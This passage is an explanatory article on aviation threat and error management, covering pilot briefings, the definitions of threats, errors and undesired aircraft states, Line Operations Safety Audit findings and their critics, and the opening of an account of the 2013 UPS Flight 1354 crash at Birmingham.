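# Threat and error management briefings: anticipating the risks of one particular task

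## How pilots prepare, and what counts as a threat, an error and an undesired state

Threat and error management (TEM) is a safety framework for airline crews. Crews who follow it try to anticipate, recognise and recover from common problems such as storms, awkward instructions from controllers, equipment faults and their own slips. Researchers at the University of Texas developed it with several airlines in the 1990s, using audits in which observers sat in the cockpit on scheduled flights. In *Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA)* (2003), Klinect, Murray and colleagues argued that because threats and errors occur every day, what matters is how the crew manages them.

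Pilots often meet the framework through Merritt and Klinect's *Defensive Flying for Pilots* (2006). The title comes from a comparison with defensive driving courses, which teach people who can already steer and change gear how to keep a safety margin on a bad road. By then, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air transport, had made TEM training mandatory for airline crews on international routes.

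Much of the framework's practical use comes from what pilots tell each other before anything has happened. *Rethinking the Briefing* (Loudon and Moriarty, 2017) describes how Alaska Airlines rebuilt its departure and approach briefings around the threats of the particular flight. The content of such a briefing depends on what counts as a threat, which is less obvious than the ordinary meaning of the word suggests.

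### Two pilots, a checklist and a briefing

An airliner normally has two pilots at the controls. One is the pilot flying, who controls the path of the aircraft and stays responsible for it even while the autopilot is on. The other is the pilot monitoring, who watches the aircraft and its systems, calls out any deviation from the intended path and steps in if necessary. These definitions come from *Standard Operating Procedures and Pilot Monitoring Duties for Flight Deck Crewmembers* (2017), a circular from the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The captain and first officer can each take either role, and they swap by saying so aloud.

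The second role used to be called "pilot not flying", and Merritt and Klinect's tables still use that name. The FAA had already complained in *AC 120-71A* (2003) that the old name "misses the point", because accident data and studies of crews showed how much depends on that pilot's monitoring.

Both pilots follow standard operating procedures, which are written and tested routines that an airline applies in the same way throughout its operation. These procedures include checklists. Typically the pilots first set the switches from memory, moving across the panels in a practised order. Then one pilot reads out an item, such as "autobrake", and the other looks at the switch and answers with its actual setting. The FAA discourages the answers "set" and "checked" because they make a wrong setting harder to catch. After the last item, the pilot leading the checklist announces that it is complete.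 Each item has a right answer, and the airline chooses the items long before it knows the details of a particular flight.

A briefing is a short talk in which the pilots discuss an upcoming departure or arrival. According to the FAA's *Risk Management Handbook*, its purpose is for each pilot to agree on the plan, ask for clarification and question any inconsistency. This discussion has no right answers known in advance, but an airline can set the topics beforehand. The more topics it sets, the more the briefing resembles a checklist read aloud.

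Crew resource management (CRM) is the use of all the people, equipment and information available to the crew to fly safely and efficiently. Briefing and cross-checking belong to both CRM and TEM. According to the FAA's *AC 120-90* (2006), a circular on cockpit audits, CRM also covers leadership and open communication, while TEM also covers equipment, procedures and regulation.

### The three definitions

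Merritt and Klinect define a threat as an event, or someone else's error, that meets three conditions. It must occur "outside the influence of the flight crew", which they gloss as not caused by the crew, add to "the operational complexity of a flight", and need "crew attention and management if safety margins are to be maintained". A threat need not involve malice or even much danger, so a crowded radio frequency counts as one.

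They sort threats by whether the airline has direct control over the source.

| Source | Type | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Weather | Thunderstorms, icing, wind shear |
| Environment | Airport | Faint markings, a closed taxiway, poor braking |
| Environment | Air traffic control | A clearance that is hard to meet, a reroute, a controller's error |
| Environment | Operational pressure | High terrain, nearby traffic, a busy radio frequency |
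| Airline | Aircraft | A fault in an engine, a system or the automation |
| Airline | Operational pressure | Delays, a late inbound aircraft |
| Airline | Cabin | Interruptions, a flight attendant's error |
| Airline | Dispatch and paperwork | A wrong load sheet, late changes |
| Airline | Ground and ramp | Loading and fuelling problems, de-icing |
| Airline | Maintenance | Repairs at the gate, mistakes in the maintenance log |
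| Airline | Manuals and charts | Missing information, misprints |

Sorting threats this way helps an airline see where it can act. It can fix a bad load sheet at the office that produces it, but it can't remove a mountain. The distinction matters less to the two pilots on the day, because they have to deal with both kinds of threat.

The same paper defines an error as something the crew does or fails to do that leads to "a deviation from crew or organizational intentions or expectations", reduces safety margins and makes an adverse event more probable. There are three types. Aircraft handling errors concern speed, direction and configuration, and include dialling a wrong altitude into the autopilot. Procedural errors are departures from regulations, manuals or standard procedures, such as a missed callout. Communication errors are misunderstandings between the pilots or with someone outside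 the cockpit. Where the types seem to overlap, SKYbrary's *Threat and Error Management (TEM) in Flight Operations*, an online article based on a 2005 paper by Dan Maurino of ICAO, classifies the error by whether the pilot was dealing with the aircraft, a procedure or a person when it occurred. Merritt and Klinect's list also includes omitting a briefing, or missing an item in one, as a procedural error.

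A threat is mismanaged when it causes a crew error or is linked to one. Merritt and Klinect give the example of a gate agent who interrupts a checklist, so that the pilots never finish it and don't notice that the flaps are set wrong for take-off. The interruption is a threat because it came from outside the crew, while the unfinished checklist is the crew's error.

The third term, an undesired aircraft state, is a position, speed, attitude or configuration that results from what the crew did or failed to do and that "clearly reduces safety margins". Examples are an unstable approach (too fast, too high or otherwise outside the airline's limits), a turn onto the wrong taxiway, and the wrong anti-ice setting in icing conditions. A malfunction can reduce safety margins just as much, but it counts as a threat because the crew did not cause it.

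An undesired state is also one that the crew can still recover from. SKYbrary gives the example of a stable approach that becomes unstable and ends with the aircraft running off the runway. The unstable approach is the undesired state, and the excursion is an outcome that the crew can no longer reverse. The boundary has shifted slightly over the years. Helmreich, Klinect and Wilhelm (1999), in *Models of Threat, Error, and CRM in Flight Operations*, counted a landing at the wrong airport as an undesired state, although the crew can do little to recover once the flight is over.

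### Expected and unexpected threats

In the 1999 paper, Helmreich and colleagues also divided threats into expected ones, such as terrain, forecast weather and airport conditions, and unexpected ones, such as commands from air traffic control, system malfunctions and operational pressures. This distinction matters most for briefings because a crew can brief only the expected threats by name; it can't know in advance, for example, which valve will stick. If the forecast has thunderstorms west of the field at the time of arrival, the pilots can decide beforehand which way they will turn and how much fuel they can use while waiting.

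The same threat can be anticipated or unanticipated, depending on what the crew knows that day. *Safety behaviours* (2019), published by Australia's Civil Aviation Safety Authority (CASA), lists forecast or known bird activity as an anticipated threat and unforecast bird activity as an unanticipated one. Wires and other obstacles also appear in both lists. Pilots prepare so that they can anticipate more of the threats, for example by carefully reading the notices for their destination.

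A briefing can also partly prepare pilots for unexpected threats. Controllers' commands were classed as unexpected in 1999, yet Merritt and Klinect recommend briefing an alternate runway in case of a late change. The pilots don't know whether a change will come, but they know such changes happen and can think one through while they have time. Such a contingency plan covers a class of events, and a crew doesn't have time to brief every class.

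CASA and SKYbrary both add latent threats, which pilots may be unable to see during a flight. SKYbrary's examples include flaws in equipment design, optical illusions and shortened turnaround schedules. Finding latent threats usually takes safety analysis across many flights. Once the airline has found one and told its pilots, a crew can brief it like any other known condition. For example, they can brief a sloping runway that makes an approach look higher or lower than it is.

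The FAA's handbook for pilots has a different emphasis. It covers foreseeable hazards under risk management, before departure, and keeps its chapter on TEM for strategies once the flight has begun. Its examples of common threats therefore include unforecast weather, unreported poor braking and a runway that closes while the aircraft is on its way. CASA also treats the decision whether to go as risk management, but it wants pilots to state anticipated threats and their countermeasures before take-off and again before any significant phase, such as an approach to an unfamiliar airport. The difference is partly one of labels, but a pilot who had learned only the FAA's usage might not know what threats to brief at the gate.

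### Runway 26R for 26L

Merritt and Klinect give a short example that uses most of the vocabulary. A crew is going to land on runway 26L. The number means the runway points roughly west, at about 260 degrees on the compass, and the letter means it is the left of a parallel pair.

While setting up the approach, the crew enters the data for runway 26R into the flight management system, the computer that holds the route and feeds it to the autopilot. This is an aircraft handling error. It has not yet changed the aircraft's path, and correcting it would take a few keystrokes.

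Standard procedure requires the crew to cross-check the entry, but the check does not catch the wrong letter. Merritt and Klinect do not explain why. The FAA warns in its circular on procedures that crew members sometimes see what they expect to see instead of what the instruments show, and one wrong letter on a display seems easy to miss for that reason.

Then the crew executes the entry and the aircraft starts to fly a profile towards 26R, which puts it in an undesired aircraft state. If the pilots notice, they can find and fix the automation problem, or they can disconnect the autopilot and fly by hand to the correct runway. Merritt and Klinect prefer the second option: "Recover first, analyse the causes later."

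The argument for that order is that time is short. While the pilots study the computer, the aircraft keeps descending towards the wrong runway, where another aircraft may be landing, and at least one of them is looking at a keypad instead of the flight path. Flying by hand corrects the path whatever the cause was, so the pilots can wait until they are on the ground to work out why the entry was wrong.

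In SKYbrary's variant, the crew does better at first but ends up worse off. The pilots select the wrong approach and catch the mistake in a cross-check before the final part of the approach begins. Both then start reprogramming the computer, and meanwhile the aircraft flies through the radio beam that marks the runway's centreline, descends late and becomes unstable. The pilots are "locked in" to fixing their error after the aircraft itself has become the more urgent problem. SKYbrary advises using a basic autopilot mode, such as holding a heading, or flying the track by hand. This is a useful addition to Merritt and Klinect, since flying by hand towards a runway is a poor recovery for pilots who cannot see it. They may have to break off the approach and climb away, which is how Helmreich and colleagues recommend dealing with an unstable approach.

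The 26L example, as described, includes no threat that would explain the error. But parallel runways with nearly identical names are a known feature of an airport, and a crew could have discussed them half an hour earlier and agreed that both pilots would read the letter aloud before executing the entry. This might not have prevented the error, but the second pilot would have known which character on the screen to check.

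### Countermeasures, and where briefings belong

A countermeasure is a specific action that keeps a threat or an error from doing harm. Merritt and Klinect sort crews' actions into three groups, which the FAA and CASA also use.

Crews use planning countermeasures (preparation, briefings and contingency plans) to manage both anticipated and unexpected threats. For example, they might decide to turn the weather radar on early or load extra fuel for a doubtful destination. They use execution countermeasures (monitoring, cross-checking, and managing workload and automation) to detect and respond to errors. When a flight stops going according to plan, including when it is already in an undesired state, they use review countermeasures, which involve re-examining the plan, asking questions and changing the plan.

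Briefings are in the first group. In the 26L example, the cross-check that failed was an execution countermeasure, and the decision to disconnect the autopilot belongs to the review stage. A briefing could have improved the cross-check and sped up the decision, but it could not have replaced either. Pilots still have to watch for a threat after they brief it, which is harder than briefing it well.

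Crew behaviour is also only one layer of protection. Merritt and Klinect separate "hard" safeguards that come with the aircraft, such as the system that warns of nearby traffic, from "soft" ones such as regulations, procedures and checklists. SKYbrary uses "hard" more broadly, for whatever the aviation system has in place before the pilots report for duty, including checklists and briefings. Both classifications make sense. The airline requires a briefing, and perhaps sets its format, before anyone knows who will be flying, but the two pilots have to supply the content, and its quality depends on them.

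### Cases that strain the definitions

An air traffic controller's mistake is an error for the controller and a threat to the crew that receives it. According to SKYbrary's *Threat and Error Management (TEM)*, the terms have slightly different definitions depending on who is using the framework. Mistakes by ground staff are also threats to the crew. In a training case from the FAA circular on audits, a captain asks for an extra 5,000 pounds of fuel, the ground crew loads 2,000 pounds too little, and the first officer notices. The official solution is one threat and no errors, because the ground crew made the mistake and the pilots handled it.

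Deliberate shortcuts are harder to classify. In the circular's next case, a first officer runs the whole descent checklist from memory, against procedure, and the captain notices but lets it pass. Every item turns out to be right. The circular's solution is one procedural error with no consequence. The shortcut is an error under TEM because it deviates from what the crew or the airline intends, even though the first officer acted knowingly and in ordinary speech an error is unintended. The circular's wording also fits the case better than Merritt and Klinect's. They include reduced safety margins in their definition, and it is arguable whether a correctly set aircraft had lost any. The FAA defines error by the deviation alone and adds that errors "tend to" reduce the margin.

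Helmreich and colleagues listed intentional noncompliance as one of five types of error. The later scheme has three types, any of which can be intentional. This loses a useful distinction, because slips and habits need different remedies. The 1999 paper recommends a non-punitive attitude to error but explicitly excludes deliberate violations. It also acknowledges that procedures may be badly designed, and Merritt and Klinect similarly suggest that a high rate of noncompliance may mean an airline has too many procedures.

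In a third training case, observers code an error separately from the state it leads to, though the pilots presumably experienced both as a single event lasting a few seconds. During a banked turn on a visual approach, the captain lets the speed fall to 15 knots below the minimum for manoeuvring. The first officer points this out, and the captain speeds up. Observers are to record an error, which nobody detected in time, and an undesired aircraft state, which began when the speed fell below the minimum and which the crew detected and corrected.

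Fatigue is not a threat by Merritt and Klinect's first condition, because it does not come from outside the crew. ICAO defines it as a "physiological state of reduced mental or physical performance capability", a definition reproduced in *Fatigue Reporting Guidance* (2022) by IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' associations. The FAA handbook is consistent with this, listing fatigue among the causes of error. The diagram in Helmreich and colleagues doesn't support classing fatigue as a threat either, since its box for "internal threats" contains crew error.

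After a cargo jet crashed at Birmingham, Alabama, in 2013, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) asked in its *Safety Recommendation* (2014) that crews on overnight operations "brief the threat of fatigue before each departure". According to Werfelman's *‘Sooo tired’* (2014), the board reasoned that a briefing would let pilots identify the risks and reduce them before take-off and during the flight. At the time, only some preflight briefings covered fatigue, depending on the pilots. The board also calls fatigue "a manageable threat" in *Reduce Fatigue-Related Accidents*. CASA has gone further and widened the definition of a threat to include any influence that promotes an opportunity for pilot error. This definition allows for internal threats, and fatigue is the first on CASA's list, which also includes inexperience and overconfidence.

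The narrow definition, which limits threats to things outside the crew, probably arose partly because it was developed for observing flights. An observer in the cockpit's spare seat can record a thunderstorm without judging anyone, as the FAA circular instructs, but cannot see how well the captain slept. The same circular notes that pilots' own written reports can include personal factors that an observer cannot access. The narrow definition is sensible for sorting thousands of flights into comparable categories, and a strict coder could still record a demanding night schedule as the threat and the tiredness as a source of error.

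Before departure, two pilots at the gate want to know what is likely to cause them problems on that night's flight and what they can do about it. Fatigue belongs in their briefing even though its source is inside the cockpit, because they already know about it and it makes errors more likely. They can also agree on how to respond, such as by asking the controller for extra time if the approach begins to feel rushed, which the FAA's handbook suggests for any hurried pilot.

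The checklist in the US Navy training command's *T-44C Flight Briefing Guide* (CNATRA, 2018), for a twin-engined training aircraft, opens with a personal risk assessment that includes fatigue and quality of rest. The crew then decides whether to continue or cancel. Crews can easily overlook the option to cancel if they treat fatigue as just another threat to manage with a countermeasure. A briefing cannot make a fatigued pilot fit to fly, and under IFALPA's *Fatigue Reporting Guidance* (2025), pilots who are unfit through fatigue, or likely to become so, must not begin the task.

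## What observers in the cockpit found

The potential benefit of a threat briefing depends on how often threats get crews into trouble. Accident reports are a poor guide to this because they cover only the rare flights that ended badly. The best figures come from Line Operations Safety Audits (LOSA), in which an observer in the jump seat (the cockpit's spare seat) records how crews handle threats and errors on ordinary flights.

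### How the audits began

In 1994 Delta Air Lines wanted to know whether pilots were using what they had learned in its new three-day course in crew resource management once they were back at work. The airline could already watch them in simulators and on line checks, which are flights where a senior pilot assesses the crew. According to Klinect, Murray and colleagues (2003), those sources revealed gaps in skill well but showed little about how crews normally worked together. One reason, ICAO suggests in its manual on the audits (2002), is that pilots in a simulator fly "by the book" and have no schedule to keep, so they never have to trade safety against punctuality.

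Delta turned to the University of Texas, where researchers had been developing the method with federal funding since 1991, according to the FAA. Observers from the airline and the university watched 480 flights, according to Flight Safety Digest's *Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA) Provides Data on Threats and Errors* (2005), and rated each crew in areas such as leadership and monitoring. Several other airlines followed. Crews turned out to practise crew resource management quite differently from how training departments pictured it.

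Ratings of teamwork left out much of what made a flight easy or hard. Merritt and Klinect recount that the researchers first added errors to the observation form, recording who made each one, whether anyone noticed, and what resulted. They then found that they could not fully understand an error without knowing the conditions around it, so they added threats. The TEM framework developed from that form.

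Continental Airlines ran the first audit with the full form in 1996. It learned that its crews had trouble with checklists and that it had no clear guidelines on when to break off an approach, which could explain the number of unstable approaches the observers saw.

### Keeping crews from performing for the observer

The developers worried most that pilots would put on what Merritt and Klinect call an "angel performance". A crew that thinks the observer can hurt their careers will do everything properly for a few hours, and the airline will learn no more than it would from a line check. Klinect and colleagues define the method by ten characteristics, and an audit must have all ten for them to accept it as a LOSA.

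| Characteristic | What it protects against |
|---|---|
| Observation from the jump seat on normal scheduled flights | The best behaviour that pilots show on checks and training flights |
| Anonymous records, without names, dates or flight numbers | Crews faking good performance for fear that a manager will read about them |
| Voluntary participation | The suspicion that the observation is a test |
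| A signed agreement between management and the pilots' association | Managers using the data to discipline pilots |
| A form designed around safety | Records that omit the conditions the crew faced |
| Trusted and trained observers | Intimidated crews and inconsistent coding |
| A trusted place to keep the data | Leaks inside the airline |
| Sessions to clean the data | Miscoded errors, and managers who dismiss bad news as inaccurate |
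| Targets for improvement drawn from the data | A report that leads to no change, or to changes nobody can measure |
| Results reported back to pilots | Pilots deciding that nothing came of the audit and resisting the next one |

Management and the pilots' association each draw up a list of possible observers, and the airline invites people who appear on both. Most observers are the airline's own line pilots. The LOSA Collaborative, a private company that James Klinect founded in 2001 to run audits, usually adds two or three retired pilots who have watched crews at other airlines. Training takes five days and includes practice flights, after which the trainers review each observer's work. Each observer then watches no more than about 15 flights, because writing up one can take three or four hours.

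On the day of the flight, the observer asks the crew's permission and finds another flight if they refuse. Few crews refuse. If many did, Klinect and colleagues would suspend the audit, because it would mean that pilots don't trust it. In the cockpit, the observer keeps a small notebook and stays out of the way, but must know when to speak up about a safety concern.

After the flight, the observer writes a narrative of it and codes the threats and errors. The Collaborative's analysts check the codes against the narrative, and then a few people from the airline compare the data with the airline's manuals. In ICAO's example, an observer records a missed callout, but the airline's manual doesn't require that callout, so the group deletes the error. The threats and errors are counted only after these checks. *State of the art LOSA*, a French review of the method, puts the cost of an audit at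 roughly 350,000 euros, and an airline needs two audits to find out whether it has improved.

Other operators have adjusted the safeguards. The U.S. Air Force brings in observers from outside the organisation, has a contractor hold the data, and repeats the audit every two to four years, covering 200 to 300 missions each time.

Klinect and colleagues knew of no pilot who had faced discipline over anything observers saw on more than 2,200 flights. The crews' actions in front of the observers are better evidence that they were not on their best behaviour. *Intentionally Noncompliant* (Werfelman, 2013) reports a talk in which Klinect said that observers had recorded at least one deliberate departure from procedure on 49% of flights. Some crews discussed breaking a procedure while the observer listened. On one approach in a Boeing 777, a controller told the crew to hold 160 knots, and the captain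 insisted that the first officer ignore the instruction, without telling the controller.

Those pilots were clearly not behaving as they would for an examiner. Others may have taken a little more care than usual, and crews who refuse to be observed are not in the data. If an observer's presence distorts the figures, it probably makes crews look better than they are.

### What happened on 4,532 flights

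The LOSA Archive pools the audits run with the Collaborative. Its most detailed public figures are about twenty years old. Merritt and Klinect took them from 25 audits conducted between 2002 and 2006 at airlines including Qantas, Cathay Pacific, Delta and Alaska.

| | Total on 4,532 flights | Average per flight | Share mismanaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 19,053 | 4.2 | About 10% |
| Errors | 13,675 | 3.0 | About 25% |
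| Undesired aircraft states | 2,589 | 0.6 | Not given |

Only 3% of flights had no threats, so a crew that briefs "no threats today" will nearly always be wrong. Seventeen percent of flights had seven or more. Weather and air traffic control each accounted for about a quarter of the threats, aircraft problems for about 13% and airport conditions for about 7%.

Nearly three-quarters of the threats that came from the airline itself, such as paperwork errors and loading problems, arose before departure or during the taxi out. Threats from the environment were most common during descent, approach and landing, when 43% of them occurred. Departure and arrival briefings therefore have different threats to cover, and some of the departure threats will already have appeared by the time the pilots brief.

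Crews mismanaged 13% of aircraft threats, 12% of air traffic control threats and 11% of weather threats. Merritt and Klinect call air traffic control the most problematic source because its threats were common and slightly harder to handle. The difference from weather is small, perhaps 570 mismanaged threats against 520, and both counts are calculated from rounded percentages. Crews can make more use of their specific finding that difficult clearances and late changes caused the most trouble among air traffic control threats.

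Observers saw at least one error on about four flights in five. Half of all errors were procedural and a third were aircraft handling errors, but handling errors made up three-quarters of the mismanaged ones. Based on those fractions, crews mismanaged more than half of their handling errors and about one in eight of their procedural errors. A wrong speed or flap setting immediately affects the aircraft, while a missed callout usually has no consequences.

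Crews failed to detect or did not respond to about 45% of their errors. Only 25% of all errors led to another error or an undesired state, so at least 20% went unanswered and did no harm. But a crew can't tell in advance which of its unnoticed errors will be harmless.

About a third of flights entered an undesired aircraft state. The most common was a wrongly set aircraft system, followed by a speed deviation. Of the 4,532 flights, 5% (about 227) had an unstable approach, and crews abandoned only 5% of those approaches (about 11).

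Later figures are similar where the categories match. In 2013, when the archive held more than 20,000 observations from over 70 airlines, Klinect reported that about 35% of flights had a deviation in speed, height or track, or an unstable approach. Four per cent of flights had an unstable approach. Crews abandoned 3% of these approaches, landed uneventfully from 87%, and landed long, short or well off the centreline from the remaining 10%. The high proportion of uneventful landings may partly explain why so many crews continue an unstable approach. The LOSA Collaborative passed 25,000 observations in 2016 and began a continuous audit with American Airlines the next year.

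Individual airlines can be quite different from the archive as a whole. In IranAir's first audit, in 2009, observers recorded 2.19 threats per flight, about half the archive's average, but at least one error on 94% of flights (Darby, 2012, *Drawing the Line*). Two-thirds of IranAir's threats came from the airline itself, compared with about a quarter in the archive.

### How much of the trouble begins with a threat

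Merritt and Klinect traced about 30% of the 2,589 undesired aircraft states, or roughly 777, to a mismanaged threat that led to a crew error. In their example, a faded sign confuses the crew, who then turn onto the wrong runway. The other 1,800 or so began with errors they call "spontaneous", which observers did not link to any threat.

This matters for briefing design because anticipating threats directly affects only the smaller group. If crews had anticipated threats well enough to prevent all 777 cases in that group, undesired states would have fallen from about 57 per hundred flights to about 40. The actual reduction would be smaller, because no crew can name every threat beforehand.

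Errors that follow a threat seem to be more dangerous than spontaneous ones. Crews mismanaged about 1,900 of the 19,053 threats (10%). If each mismanaged threat led to one error, about 40% of those errors ended in an undesired state, compared with about 15% of spontaneous errors. The gap would be smaller if mismanaged threats led to more than one error on average, but the threat-linked errors would still be more dangerous unless that average was above two. Preventing one of them through a briefing is therefore probably more useful than preventing an average error.

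A briefing may also improve monitoring, so 30% is not a strict ceiling on what it can do. Two pilots who expect gusts might agree that the pilot monitoring will call out any speed more than five knots below target. That call will also catch a speed error unrelated to the wind.

In the 2013 figures, observers linked 30% of unstable approaches to a threat, such as a difficult clearance or bad weather. Klinect attributed the other 70% to poor hand flying. Pilots monitoring were less likely to speak up in the hand-flying cases. This may be because it is more comfortable to say that the controller has left the aircraft high than to tell a colleague that they are flying badly. The callout might feel less like criticism if the pilots had agreed on it beforehand.

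Crews rated poor at monitoring and cross-checking were twice as likely to have mismanaged errors and undesired states. Merritt and Klinect add that crews who discussed strategies for expected threats tended to mismanage fewer of them. Both findings are correlations, and good crews may simply be better at everything, including briefing.

The 30% also depends on the narrow definition of a threat, which leaves out fatigue. An exhausted pilot's slip counts as spontaneous unless the observer links it to something outside the crew, even though a briefing that covered fatigue might have prevented it.

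### Continental's fall in unstable approaches

Airlines also repeat audits to see whether a change has worked. The best-known result comes from Continental, where Captain Don Gunther wrote in 2002 that approaches failing the airline's stability criteria had fallen by 70% between its 1996 and 2000 audits. Klinect and colleagues cite this as part of the evidence that the method was ready for general use.

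Helmreich and colleagues reported a 70% reduction in unstable approaches in 1999, so an audit in 2000 can't have been their source. They did not name the airline, and they credited the reduction to changed approach procedures.

ICAO's manual describes an unnamed airline that pioneered the method, where 34.2% of approaches failed the criteria in 1996 and 13.1% in 1998, a fall of 62%. The airline may be Continental, because after the first audit it set up committees on checklists and on unstable approaches, much as Merritt and Klinect say Continental did. If so, most of the improvement came within two years, and the 70% may be a later or more rounded measurement of the same trend. But this is a guess, and the 1999 figure may belong to another airline.

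The audits may also not be comparable. Flight Safety Digest dates Continental's first systemwide TEM audit to 2000 and its second to 2004. The 1996 audit may therefore have covered only part of the network, and a different mix of routes could account for some of the change. The ICAO case also covers only 100 flight segments across the two years. If the two percentages come from those segments, split evenly, the fall is from about 17 approaches to about 7. Chance alone would seldom produce a drop that large, but with so few flights, the true size of the improvement is very uncertain.

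According to ICAO, the airline defined a bad approach more strictly in the second measurement, which would make the fall more impressive. But according to the manual, the airline also replaced its old "perfect approach" parameters with defined tolerances, which sounds more like a relaxation.

The airline's flight data programme, which uses aircraft recorders rather than observers, showed a similar decline for 1998. This is the best evidence that the improvement was real, because it makes it unlikely that the observers had merely become more lenient.

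It is unclear what caused the improvement. The airline changed its procedures, checklists and training at around the same time, and it had no control group. Airlines also choose their worst problems as targets, and an unusually bad rate will often improve somewhat by itself. The order of events is unclear too. Merritt and Klinect describe a one-day TEM course for all pilots as part of the response to the 1996 audit, but in the LOSA Collaborative's timeline, Continental introduced its first such course in 2000. If the later date is right, the course can't explain a fall that Helmreich and colleagues reported in 1999.

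None of these accounts credits briefings. The airlines with the lowest rates in 2013, under 1%, typically required the aircraft to be stable by 1,500 feet above the airport and asked pilots who had flown unstable approaches what had happened. Continental's result is decent evidence that an airline can reduce unstable approaches by measuring them and acting on the findings, but it provides almost no evidence about what pilots should say to each other at the gate.

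IranAir's second audit found improvement in every category of error after the airline revised procedures, sent memos to its pilots and changed its courses, but it also had no comparison group. The airline's minimum was ten observations per fleet, but ICAO advises treating data from fewer than 25 crews as case studies.

### Whether there are errors to count

All these figures rest on the assumption that an observer can find and count threats and errors. Sidney Dekker and Johan Lundström, then at Lund University's school of aviation, reject that assumption in *From Threat and Error Management (TEM) to Resilience* (2007). They call counting the threats and errors that a crew manages successfully "useless" as a measure of how well the crew copes.

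One of their reasons is that a good outcome doesn't show that the crew handled the situation well. This complaint applies to the archive, which treats a threat as well managed if no crew error follows. A crew that ignores a thunderstorm and happens to miss it could therefore raise the success rate, so some of the 90% success rate for threats must be due to luck. Klinect confirmed in a correction to Werfelman's article that the outcome also decides whether an error counts as mismanaged, however the crew responded.

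Dekker and Lundström's other, more basic reason is that what one pilot regards as a threat is a normal day at work for another, and whose view prevails in a cockpit can depend more on rank than on insight. They therefore see an observer's tally as a record of the observer's own judgments. They would rather watch how a crew talks about risk, for example whether the pilots discuss an unstable approach during the briefing and make it clear that the first officer may take over.

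*Doctors Are More Dangerous Than Gun Owners* (Dekker, 2007) gives some evidence for the argument. Erik Hollnagel and René Amalberti sent pairs of observers, each with one psychologist and one air traffic controller, to count errors in a working control room. The psychologists and controllers had the same training in the method, yet they recorded different numbers and kinds of error, and only a few errors appeared on both lists. The controllers being observed said that both groups had got it wrong. Much of what looked like error was a deliberate way of dealing with a problem they had foreseen.

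Dekker also objects to the error categories. In the early audits, a wrong altitude in the flight computer could be a procedural error, or a proficiency error if the pilot didn't know how to use the computer. The French review similarly notes that non-standard radio phrases could fit three of the categories. It concludes that an observer who never asks the pilots is only forming a hypothesis, and recommends debriefing the crew after the flight.

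A debriefing would help, but pilots who know they will have to explain themselves afterwards may start to treat the flight as a check, which the design is meant to prevent. The U.S. Air Force explicitly rules out debriefings and interviews about what happened. The developers avoided the problem by dropping proficiency as a category. In the later scheme, a wrong altitude entry is an aircraft handling error whatever the pilot knew. The observer no longer has to guess at the cause, but the airline learns less about whether it needs better training or better procedures.

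The observers' training is an argument for trusting the counts. In *The link between safety attitudes and observed performance in flight operations*, observers trained until their calibration reached .80 or higher. Gunther told Flight Safety Digest that non-pilots made about 15% of Continental's observations, and that there was "very little difference" in content and grading between their observations and the pilots'. If so, Continental's observers agreed far better than those in the control room. But Gunther was giving an impression, and Continental's non-pilots first had to learn to land the aircraft in a simulator, which may have led them to see a flight much as pilots do.

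The data-cleaning sessions are a stronger answer because they remove personal opinions about good flying and keep only deviations from the airline's written procedures. This makes the counts more consistent within one airline but harder to compare between airlines, since crews can miss more callouts when their manual requires more.

The three airlines in the 1999 paper by Helmreich and colleagues make a good test of the dispute.

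| | Airline A | Airline B | Airline C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats per flight segment | 3.3 | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| Errors per flight segment | 0.86 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| Errors with consequences | 18% | 25% | 7% |

Airline A's crews met about eight times as many threats as Airline C's. Helmreich and colleagues attribute the variation mainly to organisational culture and partly to different operating environments. Culture could well explain the errors, but it is a less natural explanation for threats, which by definition come from outside the crew. Culture can still affect some threats, since a badly run airline will give its pilots more wrong load sheets. Another possibility, based on Dekker's argument, is that Airline C's observers saw busy radio frequencies and late changes as normal and didn't write them down.

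Observers at Airline C recorded the most errors, which suggests they weren't careless about everything. Members of the Texas team also took part in all three audits, which Helmreich and colleagues say makes the comparison valid. But the observers at Airline C could still have used a different threshold for recording threats. Two observers, one from each airline, could show whether this was so by coding the same flights independently. Calibration during training is similar, but it doesn't show how well observers agree weeks later, when each is alone with a crew.

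One later result supports the defenders. In the 2013 archive, crews with no deliberate departures from procedure made an average of 2.1 unintentional errors per flight, and crews with two or more departures made 7.5, but both groups faced about the same average number of threats. If the counts mainly reflected how strict each observer was, flights with more recorded errors should also have had more recorded threats. Observers therefore seem to have been recording something about the flights themselves, at least when it came to threats. The link between deliberate departures and unintentional errors is less certain, because an observer who is strict about one may be strict about the other.

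The counts are therefore most trustworthy when one airline compares itself over time, using the same rules and observer training. They are also most reliable for things with a physical limit, such as a speed ten knots off the clearance, which a flight recorder can confirm. Averages across airlines deserve more caution, because better coding can remove differences between observers but not differences between airlines' routes. In 1999 Helmreich and colleagues wrote that the database could not represent industry norms because airlines varied too much. By 2006 Merritt and Klinect were deriving industry averages from it, arguing that quality control had made the audits comparable.

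The 30% figure depends more on the observer's judgment than most figures do, because the observer has to decide whether a particular threat led to a particular error. Threats probably start a substantial minority of undesired states, but the exact share is uncertain. An airline deciding what its crews should brief would do better to look at its own flights, as Alaska Airlines did when it used its audit data to redesign its briefings.

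## The Birmingham crash and the case against reciting standard items

Alaska Airlines reviewed its briefings because of the crash of UPS Flight 1354, an Airbus A300 freighter that came down short of the runway at Birmingham, Alabama, on 14 August 2013, killing both pilots. Investigators found nothing wrong with the aircraft. Advocates of threat-forward briefings, which begin with the threats to the particular flight, often cite the crash as a case where a crew briefed everything the rules required and missed what mattered, but the investigation supports only part of that account.

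### A night approach without vertical guidance

The flight left Louisville, Kentucky, at 4:03 a.m. Birmingham time and was due at 4:51. Birmingham's main runway has an instrument landing system, whose radio beams guide an aircraft sideways and vertically, but maintenance on the edge lights closed that runway from 4:00 to 5:00. The alternative was runway 18, which is shorter and had only a nonprecision approach, called a localizer approach, available to the crew. On this approach, a radio beam marks the centreline but nothing on the ground guides the descent.

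The crew's paperwork included a notice that the long runway was closed. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's account of the full investigation report, investigators could not confirm that the pilots had noticed it. The dispatcher knew about the closure but did not discuss it with them. If the flight had left nine minutes later, the runway would have been due to reopen as they arrived.

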